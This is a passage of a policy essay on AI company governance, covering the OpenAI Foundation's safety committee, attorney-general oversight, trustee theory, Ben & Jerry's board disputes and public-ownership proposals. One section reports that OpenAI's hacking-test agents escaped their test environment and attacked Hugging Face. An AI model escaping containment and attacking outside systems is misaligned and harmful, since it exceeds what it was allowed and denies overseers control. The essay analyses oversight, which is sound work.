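The Foundation's most specific power belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. Kolter chairs it, and Christiano joined it in September. D'Angelo is also a member, according to Inside Philanthropy, so at least one person on the committee sits on both boards.

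The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also agreed to give the committee a contractual "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair attends all meetings of the company's board and board committees, and receives the same materials as the directors.

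In May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more data had held up releases on many other occasions, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. This is better evidence than outsiders have about Anthropic's trustees, whose only known actions are appointments. However, it comes from the committee's own chair and lacks details about the models and the reasons for the requests.

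A more serious case came two months later, in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own). The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain lists earlier warnings. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the company did not need to stop them. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. About 700 of some 1,200 agents then took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible.

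None of these models was up for release at the time, so a power to block releases would not have helped. The committee's authority over development was broad enough to cover the tests, but the committee could have used it only if somebody had told them about the warnings. Outsiders don't know whether anybody did. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

The committee's members work part-time. In September, Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them supervise the company, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the public benefit corporation was the part that ensured safety. He may have been describing where the safety researchers work, but the answer is still surprising from the chair of a body whose committee can overrule the company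 on safety.

The written limits of the committee's power are also hard to check. OpenAI has not published the contract with the company or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. It hasn't explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security" either. A narrow reading would cover little more than new model releases, while a broad one might include military contracts.

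### The attorney general as humanity's lawyer

A company's stockholders can sue if its directors neglect them. A charity has no owners, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous and too vaguely defined to act together. If a charity exists to feed the hungry, no particular hungry person has a right to a meal from it, and a court cannot hear from everyone who might need one. The law therefore relies on a public official, usually the state's attorney general, to enforce the charity's purpose.

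Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice says that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in California, including those from other states. Somebody in Kenya who thinks the Foundation has betrayed its mission can write to either official, but would not normally be able to sue.

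This representation is real in law, but it is odd in practice because the voters of two American states elect the lawyers who represent everyone else. Those voters also have their own interests. The preamble to California's agreement mentions thousands of jobs, over a billion dollars a year of economic impact and future tax revenue. The first condition keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state, which matters little to humanity as a whole.

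The attorneys general obtained about 20 conditions in return for not objecting to the restructuring. Besides the Foundation's control and the committee's powers, the main ones are these:

- The company publishes a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission.
- Members of a Foundation board committee meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff meet it quarterly.
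- The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction of its Class N rights. The attorney general may hire experts to review these transactions at the Foundation's expense.
- The company supplies the Foundation with staff, research and technology free of charge. If the two disagree about how much the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

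Disputes over California's agreement go to a court in San Francisco. The 21-day notice requirement is weaker than a veto, because an attorney general who objects to a transaction still has to persuade a judge to stop it. But it gives the attorney general enough time to sue before the transaction goes through.

Not For Private Gain, an open letter whose signatories included a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two AI safety groups, had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring altogether. The table draws on the letter's comparison.

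| Matter | Structure from 2019, which the campaigners wanted to keep | OpenAI's proposal of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission before profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions only |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | None beyond a minority stockholder's | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| AGI, once developed | The nonprofit governs it | No such right | No such right beyond the general powers above |
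| Promise to stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project close to AGI | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, as a published principle outside the company's charter |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of equity, plus all profits above a cap on investors' returns | Reportedly $30 billion, about 9–19%, with no profits above a cap | 26% and a warrant, with no profits above a cap |

The campaigners won back much of what the proposal would have removed. They called the outcome a substantial improvement on the proposal, but still thought the restructuring was contrary to OpenAI's mission. The loss of the profit cap is the hardest change to assess. If OpenAI became extremely profitable, the old arrangement would have sent everything above the cap to the nonprofit, while the new one would send it about a quarter, plus whatever the warrant brings. If its profits were more modest, 26% would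 be worth far more than 2%. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail about the cap or the warrant to allow a full comparison.

The EyesOnOpenAI coalition, an alliance of California nonprofits, campaigned at the same time but focused more on the charity's assets, which it wanted a body independent of the company to control. The result partly meets that goal. The Foundation has the assets, but the company's directors hold most of the Foundation's board seats. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not answer a reporter's request for details of any safeguards for the Foundation's independence.

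Both attorneys general promised to keep watching, and the Hugging Face attack gave them a reason to act. Bonta opened an investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued. According to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), his central claim is that a lack of safeguards led to the attack. An attorney general can bring that kind of claim against companies that no charity controls. A suit would test the Foundation itself only if it addressed whether the Foundation's directors neglected the mission when they supervised the company.

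Musk, who helped found OpenAI, tried to enforce the mission as a private citizen. He argued that OpenAI had betrayed its promise to the public by becoming a for-profit business, and he lost (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*). He also owned a competing AI company, which made him an awkward representative of humanity's interests. His defeat does not settle what an attorney general could win, because an attorney general sues on the public's behalf and needs no personal connection to the charity. The trial also put Kolter and Taylor under oath, and much of what the public knows about the committee comes from their answers.

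### What the board could not do in November 2023

The nonprofit had more formal power in 2023 than it has now. It controlled the management of the whole business, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. When they dismissed Altman, they said he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave few details, and he returned within five days.

The directors could legally choose the chief executive but could not make employees work for that person. A walkout would have left the company with hardly any staff. The board also had not prepared the employees or the public for its decision. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter against it. D'Angelo and Altman are the only directors from the time of the dismissal who sit on the board today. Taylor, who became chair in the settlement, still holds that position.

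In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the for-profit. This is slightly overstated. The nonprofit tried to do so in 2023 and failed, but the two delays Kolter described suggest that smaller interventions can succeed. Postponing a release takes up some staff time and loses the company some revenue, but it doesn't threaten anyone's job or the value of their shares the way losing a chief executive does.

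A second dismissal might be even harder. In 2023 the nonprofit reportedly owned about 2% of the business. Its stake is now worth well over $100 billion, and the Foundation needs that money for its grants. A mass resignation could wipe out much of the stake's value, so the directors would have to risk most of the charity's money to enforce its purpose.

### The six questions applied to the Foundation

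**Who chooses it?** The Foundation's sitting directors choose new ones, so it is as weak on this point as Anthropic's Trust. The present board originated in the 2023 settlement. The attorneys general required two directors to stay off the company's board but let OpenAI choose the people.

Ordinarily, only the other directors can remove a director of the OpenAI Foundation. Stockholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but not the Foundation's. An attorney general can go to court over a serious breach of duty, which gives elected officials some power over the Foundation's directors. But those officials could not dismiss a director merely for a decision they thought unwise.

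**To whom does it report?** The Foundation does considerably better than the Trust. Its leaders meet a public official twice a year, its tax filings show what it owns and gives away, and the company must publish an annual report on its mission. But the content of the meetings is secret. The company also writes the annual report itself, and the agreement doesn't require it to describe how the committee voted or what the committee asked for. The first report was due in late October 2026.

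**Who can enforce its duties?** The Foundation does best on this question. Two elected attorneys general have a legal duty to protect its purpose, and they have an agreement with specific terms to enforce. Only Anthropic and certain long-term stockholders can enforce the Trust's agreement. An attorney general can still choose not to act, and a state with a large AI industry may be reluctant to damage it. Bonta's suit shows at least that he is willing to take OpenAI to court.

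The Foundation's biggest weakness is its lack of independence. Nine of its eleven directors share responsibility for the company they supervise, several have business ties to it, and the Foundation's wealth rises and falls with the company's share price. Anthropic's trustees are much more independent, since they are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Christiano's appointment helped, because he has spent his career working on the risks that the committee is supposed to assess, but he and Kolter have only two votes between them.

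**What can it decide?** On paper, the Foundation has more power than the Trust. It appoints the whole board, must approve changes to the mission, and has a committee that can stop a release. The attorneys general made these powers conditions of the restructuring, so the company cannot quietly drop them before a stock market listing.

Suppose the committee blocks a model that the company expects to earn billions of dollars, and the executives object. The committee is part of the Foundation's board, which could presumably vote by majority to narrow the committee's authority or replace its members. The agreement requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but not before a change of members.

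## When unelected trustees serve the public and when they fail

The public did not choose Anthropic's trustees or the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, and it cannot dismiss them. Defenders can still argue that these boards protect people better than investors or voters would. Political theory gives that argument some support, but there is less evidence from practice, and the longest-running experiment with such a board, at Ben & Jerry's, ended in court.

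### What an unelected board can do better

A director elected by investors has a reason to release a profitable model early, because they can replace her if she doesn't. A trustee who owns no shares can hold the model back without losing money. A governor with an election coming may also be reluctant to slow down a company that employs thousands of people in the state, even if the danger is real.

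A trustee board can also recruit people who understand the technology. Most voters couldn't judge whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, and they have little reason to learn. But a virologist who can estimate the danger has no special authority to decide how much of it other people should accept in return for cheaper medicine.

Trustees also have the advantage of speed. A legislature may take years to pass a law on a kind of model that is obsolete by then, while five trustees can meet the same evening. But trustees can also slow decisions inside the company. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that managers and investors who must also win over a trust may find "sand in the gears". A defender might answer that the arrangement is meant to slow some decisions.

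The best argument for unelected trustees is that they can serve people who have no vote. An American senator answers to the adult citizens of one state, but a model released in California also affects a student in Jakarta, a ten-year-old in Ohio and people born in 2060. A senator who gave them all equal weight would probably lose the next election. A trustee whose mandate is humanity's interest can do so without that risk. But the mandate doesn't force her to. The student has no way to punish her if she neglects him, and people who aren't born yet can't complain.

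### When speaking for others needs no election

Edmund Burke is the usual authority for letting trustees follow their own judgment. He told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a member of parliament betrays them if he sacrifices his judgment to their opinion. But Burke was elected, so the voters could vote him out. By 1780 his views on Irish trade and Catholic relief had made him so unpopular in Bristol that he withdrew from the election there.

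In a 1792 letter about Ireland's Catholics, he went further and allowed that people might have "virtual" representatives they had never chosen. He said such representatives must share the interests and feelings of the people they act for, and that the arrangement would not last unless it rested on some actual representation.

An AI company's trustees meet the condition about shared interests on some subjects and fail it on others. A pandemic that began with an AI model would threaten the trustees and their families along with everyone else. They have much less in common with a call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to a model. By Burke's standard, the trustees are better representatives on catastrophes than on wages or the division of profits.

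Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2010) treats representation as a claim that someone makes and others accept or reject. Saward has used the example of the singer Bono, who said that he represented many Africans who had no voice. Bono admitted that they had not asked him to and hoped they were glad. Saward can accept a claim like this if the people it concerns come to accept it over time and were free to hear objections and refuse. Most people have probably never heard of Anthropic's trust, so their silence cannot count as acceptance.

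In *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2018), Laura Montanaro focuses more on who can reward or punish a self-appointed representative. An aid charity may speak for poor farmers, but only its donors can cut its funding. She considers such a representative democratically legitimate if the people whose interests are at stake can authorise it and hold it to account. This doesn't require an election, since members can leave an organisation and a community can publicly disown a spokesman. At both AI companies, however, executives, employees and investors are best placed to put pressure on the guardians.

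Jennifer Rubenstein's idea of "surrogate accountability", from a 2007 article, fits the trustees better. A surrogate is a third party that punishes a powerful organisation on behalf of people too weak to do it themselves, as when consumers boycott a clothing brand over conditions in its factories. The surrogate needs a standard to apply, information about what happened, and a penalty that hurts the organisation. Rubenstein accepts surrogates as second-best where the affected people cannot impose penalties. She warns that a surrogate may apply its own standards instead of theirs, and that it usually doesn't answer to them.

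A good board of AI trustees could be a surrogate in this sense, for example by dismissing directors on behalf of hospital patients who will never have a vote in the company. This role is more modest than representing humanity, and it gives the trustees no authority to say what the patients think about anything else.

Future generations are a problem for all of these theories because they can't accept a representative's claim to speak for them, as in Saward's theory, or join Montanaro's constituency. An elected parliament represents them no better than a trust does, so trustees have neither a special disadvantage nor special authority here.

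### Ben & Jerry's and the risk of doing too much

Fried and his colleague Idan Reiter, who judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, study "investor-overriding guardians" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026). These guardians are self-appointed people who can override a company's investors for the sake of a mission. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors and a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They call guardians "fully insulated" if investors cannot end the arrangement. They consider Anthropic's guardians only partly insulated, because a supermajority of stockholders could end it.

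Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, giving way because the company needs investors' money and its employees own shares. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but they also warn that guardians may take a drastic step that hurts investors and sets back the mission too, which they call "double trouble". Guardians have no boss and no financial incentive to pursue the mission well. A company can reward managers for profit, but it can't easily write a bonus for benefiting society, because the goal is too open-ended.

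The main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the Vermont ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board with eleven seats. Unilever filled two, and nine went to independent directors who elected their own successors. Only a majority of the independent directors could have one of them removed. The board looked after the company's social mission, brand and charitable giving, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

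For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private, and the directors sometimes got their way. The directors say that they objected in 2008 to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept it open.

The open conflict began over sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales there and would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Against the board's wishes, the announcement also promised that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". Israeli law did not let a seller refuse some areas and supply others, so leaving the West Bank would in practice have meant leaving Israel too.

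At least six US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and New York's fund alone had held $111 million of its stock. The directors had tried to let Zinger's licence lapse, and he sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him ownership of the business, with the right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal at OpenAI. The directors acted at least partly out of concern about safety and nearly destroyed their investors' holdings. Altman kept his job, and some of the most safety-minded researchers left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose fully insulated guardians again. They also doubt that regulators can rely on companies to adopt guardians voluntarily, because companies without guardians will take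 on any profitable project that a company with them gives up.

### How far the lesson carries

Fried and Reiter draw only cautious conclusions from three companies. They say guardians might work well for a long time, but they don't know whether fully insulated ones are good for society at OpenAI. In the near future, they doubt that OpenAI's present directors will repeat 2023, and they think the temptation to put profit first may be greater. In the long term, they worry about the directors' successors, since nobody in 2000 would have expected an ice cream company's board to fight its owner over the West Bank. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

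The harm to Unilever's investors is hard to measure. The paper reports that the company lost almost $10 billion in market value very quickly, but Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. One of the news reports it cites blamed rising commodity prices. Gioino gives a much larger loss, $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but other causes had even more time to contribute to it. The OpenAI example has a similar weakness, because safety researchers might have left anyway and nobody can observe how safe the company would be if the board had done nothing.

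The comparison with AI companies is weak in other ways too:

- An ice cream company's mission has little to do with preventing disasters. A delayed model might cost investors a few months of revenue and spare outsiders a catastrophe. The paper's test counts the investors' loss and the mission as the guardians saw it, so it leaves out how well outsiders fared.
- Ben & Jerry's directors could not appoint the chief executive or spend the company's money. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board and has a committee that can block a release.
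- The 2021 decision was arguably outside the directors' job. Fried and Reiter themselves argue that it did not fit the company's historical, "nonpartisan" mission. Halting a dangerous model is squarely within an AI guardian's job.
- OpenAI warned its early investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". They had less reason than Unilever's shareholders to be surprised when a mission came before profit.

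The paper also predates Anthropic's listing. If thezvi is right that founders and employees can now overrule the Trust, the "kill switch" the paper says investors have protects outside investors only when the insiders agree with them.

Events at Ben & Jerry's since 2025 suggest that its independent directors were not fully insulated from the parent company. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which added a retroactive nine-year term limit to Ben & Jerry's bylaws. The limit removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors, and the other independent directors left after refusing to sign Magnum's code of conduct. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), only two of eight directors remained, both linked to the parent company or Unilever. ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s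 legal battle* (2026) reports that the departed directors allege the new bylaws let the board meet without any independent directors.

Magnum disputes this account. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that three directors made themselves ineligible by refusing to sign the code, and that the nine-year limit applies to boards across the business. Magnum also says its changes follow the merger agreement (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). Fried and Reiter knew about the bylaws and replied that the bylaws' legality was in dispute, and that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years.

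Like OpenAI's board in 2023, the directors had enough power to start a damaging fight but not enough to win it, which seems to be why both failed. A guardian who can settle a narrow question, such as whether a particular model goes on sale this month, is less likely to provoke a reversal than one who makes a sweeping decision that others can undo.

The brand still takes public stands under Magnum, and Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026) lists recent ones on immigration enforcement, voting rights and refugees. But co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the issue is whether the company will "take stands that not everybody agrees with". An owner will often keep the parts of a mission it accepts, so guardians matter most for the parts it dislikes. Dnews' *Ben & Jerry’s* reports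 that Cohen and his co-founder, Jerry Greenfield, have since discussed a buyout that would give employees shares, but Magnum says the brand is not for sale.

### What other stewardship bodies got right and wrong

In Denmark, foundations control several large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the company's shareholder-elected directors and uses its income for medical research and other public purposes. Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) compared foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange with other listed companies and found that the foundation-owned ones performed at least as well. This is surprising because the people who run a foundation don't get rich when its company does well.

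A later study by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen suggests that foundations are better owners when they are more separate from their companies. Among more than a hundred foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008, those with more "managerial distance" did better financially. This combined measure of separation includes how much the same people ran both the foundation and the company. The result is a correlation, which may arise because well-run foundations are more likely to keep their distance. Still, it counts against OpenAI's claim that having largely the same directors on both boards helps the mission and the business advance together.

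The financial result carries over less easily to AI companies. Fried and Reiter point out that the Novo Nordisk Foundation needs profits to pay for its good works, so it rarely has to choose between the company's profits and its own mission. An AI guardian may have to make that choice every time a profitable model looks dangerous.

An outsider can stop trustees from carrying out a decision, as happened at the Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania. The trust controls the Hershey chocolate company and uses the income to run a school for children from poor families. In July 2002 the trustees decided to sell the controlling stake to make the school's money less dependent on one business. People in Hershey, the company's home town, feared job losses. The state's attorney general, who was then running for governor, obtained a court order against the sale, and the trustees abandoned it.

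Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) compared Hershey's share price with the price expected from the wider market's movements. News of the sale raised the price by over 25%, and its cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They estimated that the intervention cost the trust about $850 million and shareholders as a whole about $2.7 billion. Share prices don't reflect the harm a factory closure would have done to the town, so these figures don't prove that the attorney general was wrong. But the trust's beneficiaries were the school's children, and he was mainly protecting other people, who could vote for him.

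The BBC Trust, which oversaw Britain's public broadcaster from 2007 to 2017, had a more democratic appointment process than most boards of trustees, because ministers in an elected government chose its members. But it had two roles that were hard to combine. It had to hold the BBC's managers to account on behalf of the people who paid for the service, while also approving the BBC's strategy and defending its independence. When members of parliament investigated large payoffs to senior managers in 2013, the Trust and a former director-general gave conflicting accounts of what the Trust had known. A government-commissioned review by David Clementi in 2016 concluded that the model was flawed because it mixed governing with regulating. The Trust's work was then divided between a new BBC board and the communications regulator, Ofcom.

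Meta did more to secure funding for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2019 it put $130 million into an irrevocable trust that pays the Board's costs, so it could not take that money back if it disliked a ruling. In 2022 it promised another $150 million. However, the Board's rulings bind Meta only on individual posts, and its recommendations on general policy are not binding. When Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025, the Board could only criticise the change afterwards.

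The Ben & Jerry's Foundation had no such protection. It relied on about $5 million a year from the company, and Unilever cut off the money in 2025 in a dispute over an audit. Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026) reports that the foundation had to leave its corporate office by 15 July 2026 and will suspend operations at the end of the year unless a court rules in its favour.

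### How to strengthen a trustee body

Six changes could repair many of these weaknesses without an election, though each has a drawback. All six need to be in documents that the company cannot amend alone, since Magnum removed Ben & Jerry's directors by changing the bylaws. None of them expands what the trustees can decide, so a board with weak powers would still need stronger ones.

1. *Publish the deeds.* The company should release the trust agreement, any side agreements with investors, and the exact votes needed to change them. This improves **reporting**, and it makes enforcement easier because outsiders can see when somebody breaks the rules. It costs little money. But investors who dislike the trustees will learn exactly how many votes they need to get rid of them, and some terms may contain real commercial secrets.

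2. *Let outsiders nominate.* A national academy of sciences, a consumer federation and a senior judge could each fill one seat, or draw up a shortlist from which the sitting trustees must choose. This improves the answer to **who chooses**. Appointments would take longer, some nominees would know little about AI, and companies would start lobbying the nominators. The nominators must be independent of the company. Ben & Jerry's (2026) stressed that it had used an outside search firm to find its three new directors in August 2026. But a search firm works for whoever hires it, and Cohen argues that the company added the directors improperly.

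3. *Set fixed terms before anyone takes office.* A single term of six years, with one or two seats changing each year, would improve **removal** and **independence**. Trustees would leave on a known date and would not need their colleagues' approval each year to stay. The deed should also allow an outside body to remove a trustee earlier for serious misconduct. The price is the loss of experienced people, and a bad but honest trustee might stay for years. Retroactive limits are worse than none, because whoever controls the rules can use them to remove a particular person.

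4. *Give the body its own staff and money.* This improves **independence** and makes its existing powers easier to use. Twenty specialists at $500,000 a year each would cost $10 million. A fund that pays out 4% a year would need $250 million to support them, which is less than 0.02% of Anthropic's valuation at its listing. The company should pay in advance and in assets other than its own shares, so that the trustees don't depend on the share price. The staff also need access to documents. Anthropic's trustees have a broad right to request information, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, but the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. The danger in secure funding is the one that worries Fried and Reiter, since well-funded guardians can pursue a bad idea for longer.

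5. *Require published reasons.* The trustees should explain major decisions within a fixed time, perhaps thirty days, and report each year on the warnings they received and the occasions when they chose not to act. This improves **reporting** and gives the public a chance to accept or reject the trustees' claim to act for it, as Saward's theory requires. Managers may share less if they expect to read about it later, and a report on an unrepaired security flaw could help criminals. A delay for such cases would be reasonable if somebody outside the company decides how long it lasts.

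6. *Name an outside party that can sue.* This improves **enforcement**. Anthropic's deed gives that right to the company and certain long-term stockholders. A different deed could give it to a public official or to the nominators, and it should say so in plain terms. In August 2026 a federal judge in New York, Kevin Castel, held that the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement gave neither Ben & Jerry's independent directors nor its foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. He let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments for themselves, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The outside party will also need money for lawyers, because the company can afford to wait. Lawsuits would delay some decisions, and rivals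 might encourage them. As at Hershey, the person who sues may be serving somebody other than the beneficiaries, so the deed should let a court reject a claim that does nothing for them.

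## Giving the public a share of ownership

Even if a company made all six of those changes, the public would still own none of it. Public equity, meaning shares held by a government, a public fund or citizens themselves, would give the public a stake. Like other shares, these carry a claim on profit and perhaps a vote.

The proposals made in 2026 differ widely. On 18 June, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would move half the stock of every large American AI company into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests for the public's benefit. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but noted that people in the industry also support sharing AI profits with the public. Four months later, Anthropic announced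 that it would put 5% of its shares into a fund that the company itself owns.

OpenAI had proposed a "public wealth fund" in April, in its paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, and Sam Altman later reportedly offered the federal government 5% of OpenAI's stock if other AI companies did the same. President Trump also likes the general idea. According to *An End to AI Competition?*, an attack on the Sanders bill by the free-market think tank American Action Forum, he thinks government stakes in AI companies could benefit taxpayers and make the companies more responsible.

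Anyone designing a public ownership scheme has to decide how the public gets the shares, who holds them, whether they carry voting rights, who casts the votes, and who receives the returns. The table compares the proposals and the US government's existing stake in the chip maker Intel on these choices.

| Proposal | How the public gets shares | Who holds them | Votes | Who receives the returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
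| Sanders's bill | A tax of half the stock, paid in new shares | A fund in the US Treasury | Yes, cast by seven commissioners | People in the US, as Congress decides |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Left to policymakers and AI companies | A public fund | Left open | Citizens, perhaps in direct payments |
| Altman's reported offer | A gift of 5% from each company | The federal government | Left open | Left open |
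| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | A gift of 5%, with possible top-ups | A subsidiary of Anthropic | None | Charities or groups that the fund selects |
| US stake in Intel | An exchange for subsidies | The federal government | Yes, but mostly cast as Intel's board recommends | The US Treasury |

### How the public gets the shares

A gift is the quickest method because it needs no new law, but the giver sets the terms. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that Anthropic's board may, but doesn't have to, add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test of a public benefit company comes when the public benefit is costly. Adding shares to the fund is an easier test, because the board would consider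 it only after everybody else's shares had risen 50% in value.

At OpenAI's autumn valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth about $62 billion. If the shares came from the Foundation's holding, a charity would be giving them to the government, and OpenAI's investors would give up nothing.

Sanders would make companies pay a tax in stock. His bill covers any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics or large AI models, so it includes chip makers as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. The American Action Forum gives the example of a company with 100 shares. Because investors already own those shares, the company has to issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, which then owns half of the 200. A founder with 20 shares goes from owning 20% of the company to 10%. Each old share is worth about half as much, since the company received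 no money for the new ones.

The tax also applies each time a company issues more stock. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion after the first payment and the public fund owns half. The company then raises $10 billion from new investors and issues matching shares to the fund. The company is now worth $210 billion and the fund still owns half, so its stake has grown by $5 billion, for which it paid nothing. The new investors will pay only what their own shares are worth, so the older private shareholders lose that $5 billion. In effect, they pay a 50% tax on all new capital. This is a serious drawback in an industry that constantly needs money. Zinner puts Anthropic's long-term spending commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing.

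Policy analysts told The Center Square, a news service, that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad. Sanders anticipated that companies might move, so one that shifted its legal home overseas would still owe the tax if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it did significant business there. These rules wouldn't apply to a start-up founded in Toronto or London.

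Other governments have bought shares. GIC, a sovereign wealth fund of Singapore, co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, and Qatar's fund also took part. Buyers need a lot of money, but existing shareholders have no reason to object to a sale at a fair price.

The United States got its Intel shares by changing the terms of a subsidy. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, most of which Congress had already provided for grants to chip makers. The method works only with companies that want public money. Anthropic, which had raised more than $100 billion from investors by the end of November, is in a strong position to refuse such a deal.

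### Who holds the shares

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Suppose a bakery with 95 shares issues five more to its own subsidiary. The holders of the 95 shares own the subsidiary too, so they still own the whole bakery. The public gains something only when the subsidiary gives away the five shares, or sells them and gives away the money. Anthropic's fund is therefore a reserve for future gifts, and the public doesn't yet own any part of it.

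The fund could still do a lot of good. Anthropic has suggested using it for large donations to charities and direct payments to particular groups of people, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The company already had a $200 million programme to study AI's effect on workers, but said that "bolder approaches may be needed". It ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, and promised further details of how it would govern the fund. As the owner, Anthropic presumably has the last word on who runs the fund, so the public has no more say in that choice than it does with the Trust.

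Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports. Anthropic's managers would then have no say over the money. But people who need cash tend to sell. When Russia privatised its industry in the early 1990s, it gave citizens vouchers exchangeable for shares. Many sold theirs cheaply, and company managers and well-connected investors ended up with much of the industry. A law can prevent quick sales. Under a 2025 tax law, the US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the child generally cannot withdraw the money before turning 18. The money must go into funds that track American stocks, and the firms that run those funds cast the shareholder votes.

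A public fund keeps the shares together, and its holdings can be narrow or broad. The fund in Sanders's bill would hold only AI stock at first, while the one OpenAI described could invest in both AI companies and the many other businesses that use AI. The narrower fund would give the public more influence over AI companies, but the broader one would be a safer investment.

### What the gift is worth

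Anthropic's fund received nearly 850 million shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which cites figures from TechCrunch. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. Dividing that among roughly 342 million US residents would give each person a one-time payment of a little over $200.

The fund's 850 million shares are consistent with "5%" only if Anthropic's stock is counted broadly. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) gives about 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering, which would make the fund's stake 6.4%. Including employees' options, stock units they haven't yet earned and shares reserved for future grants raises the count to about 18.1 billion and lowers the stake to 4.7%. The two counts also explain why news reports valued the company at either $1.1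 trillion or $1.5 trillion.

If the fund spent 5% of its value a year, as Sanders's fund would, it could pay each US resident about $10 annually, or less than a dollar a week for a family of four. The same $3.5 billion a year could make a large difference if it went to a smaller group, such as people in a few occupations who had lost their jobs to AI. This is a reason to let somebody choose the recipients, and the public would then want a say in who chooses.

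The first top-up becomes possible at about $124.50 a share. It would give the fund another 2% of the shares, bringing its holding to about 1.19 billion shares worth $148 billion, more than double its starting value. About $42 billion of the increase would come from the extra shares and about $35 billion from the higher price of the original shares.

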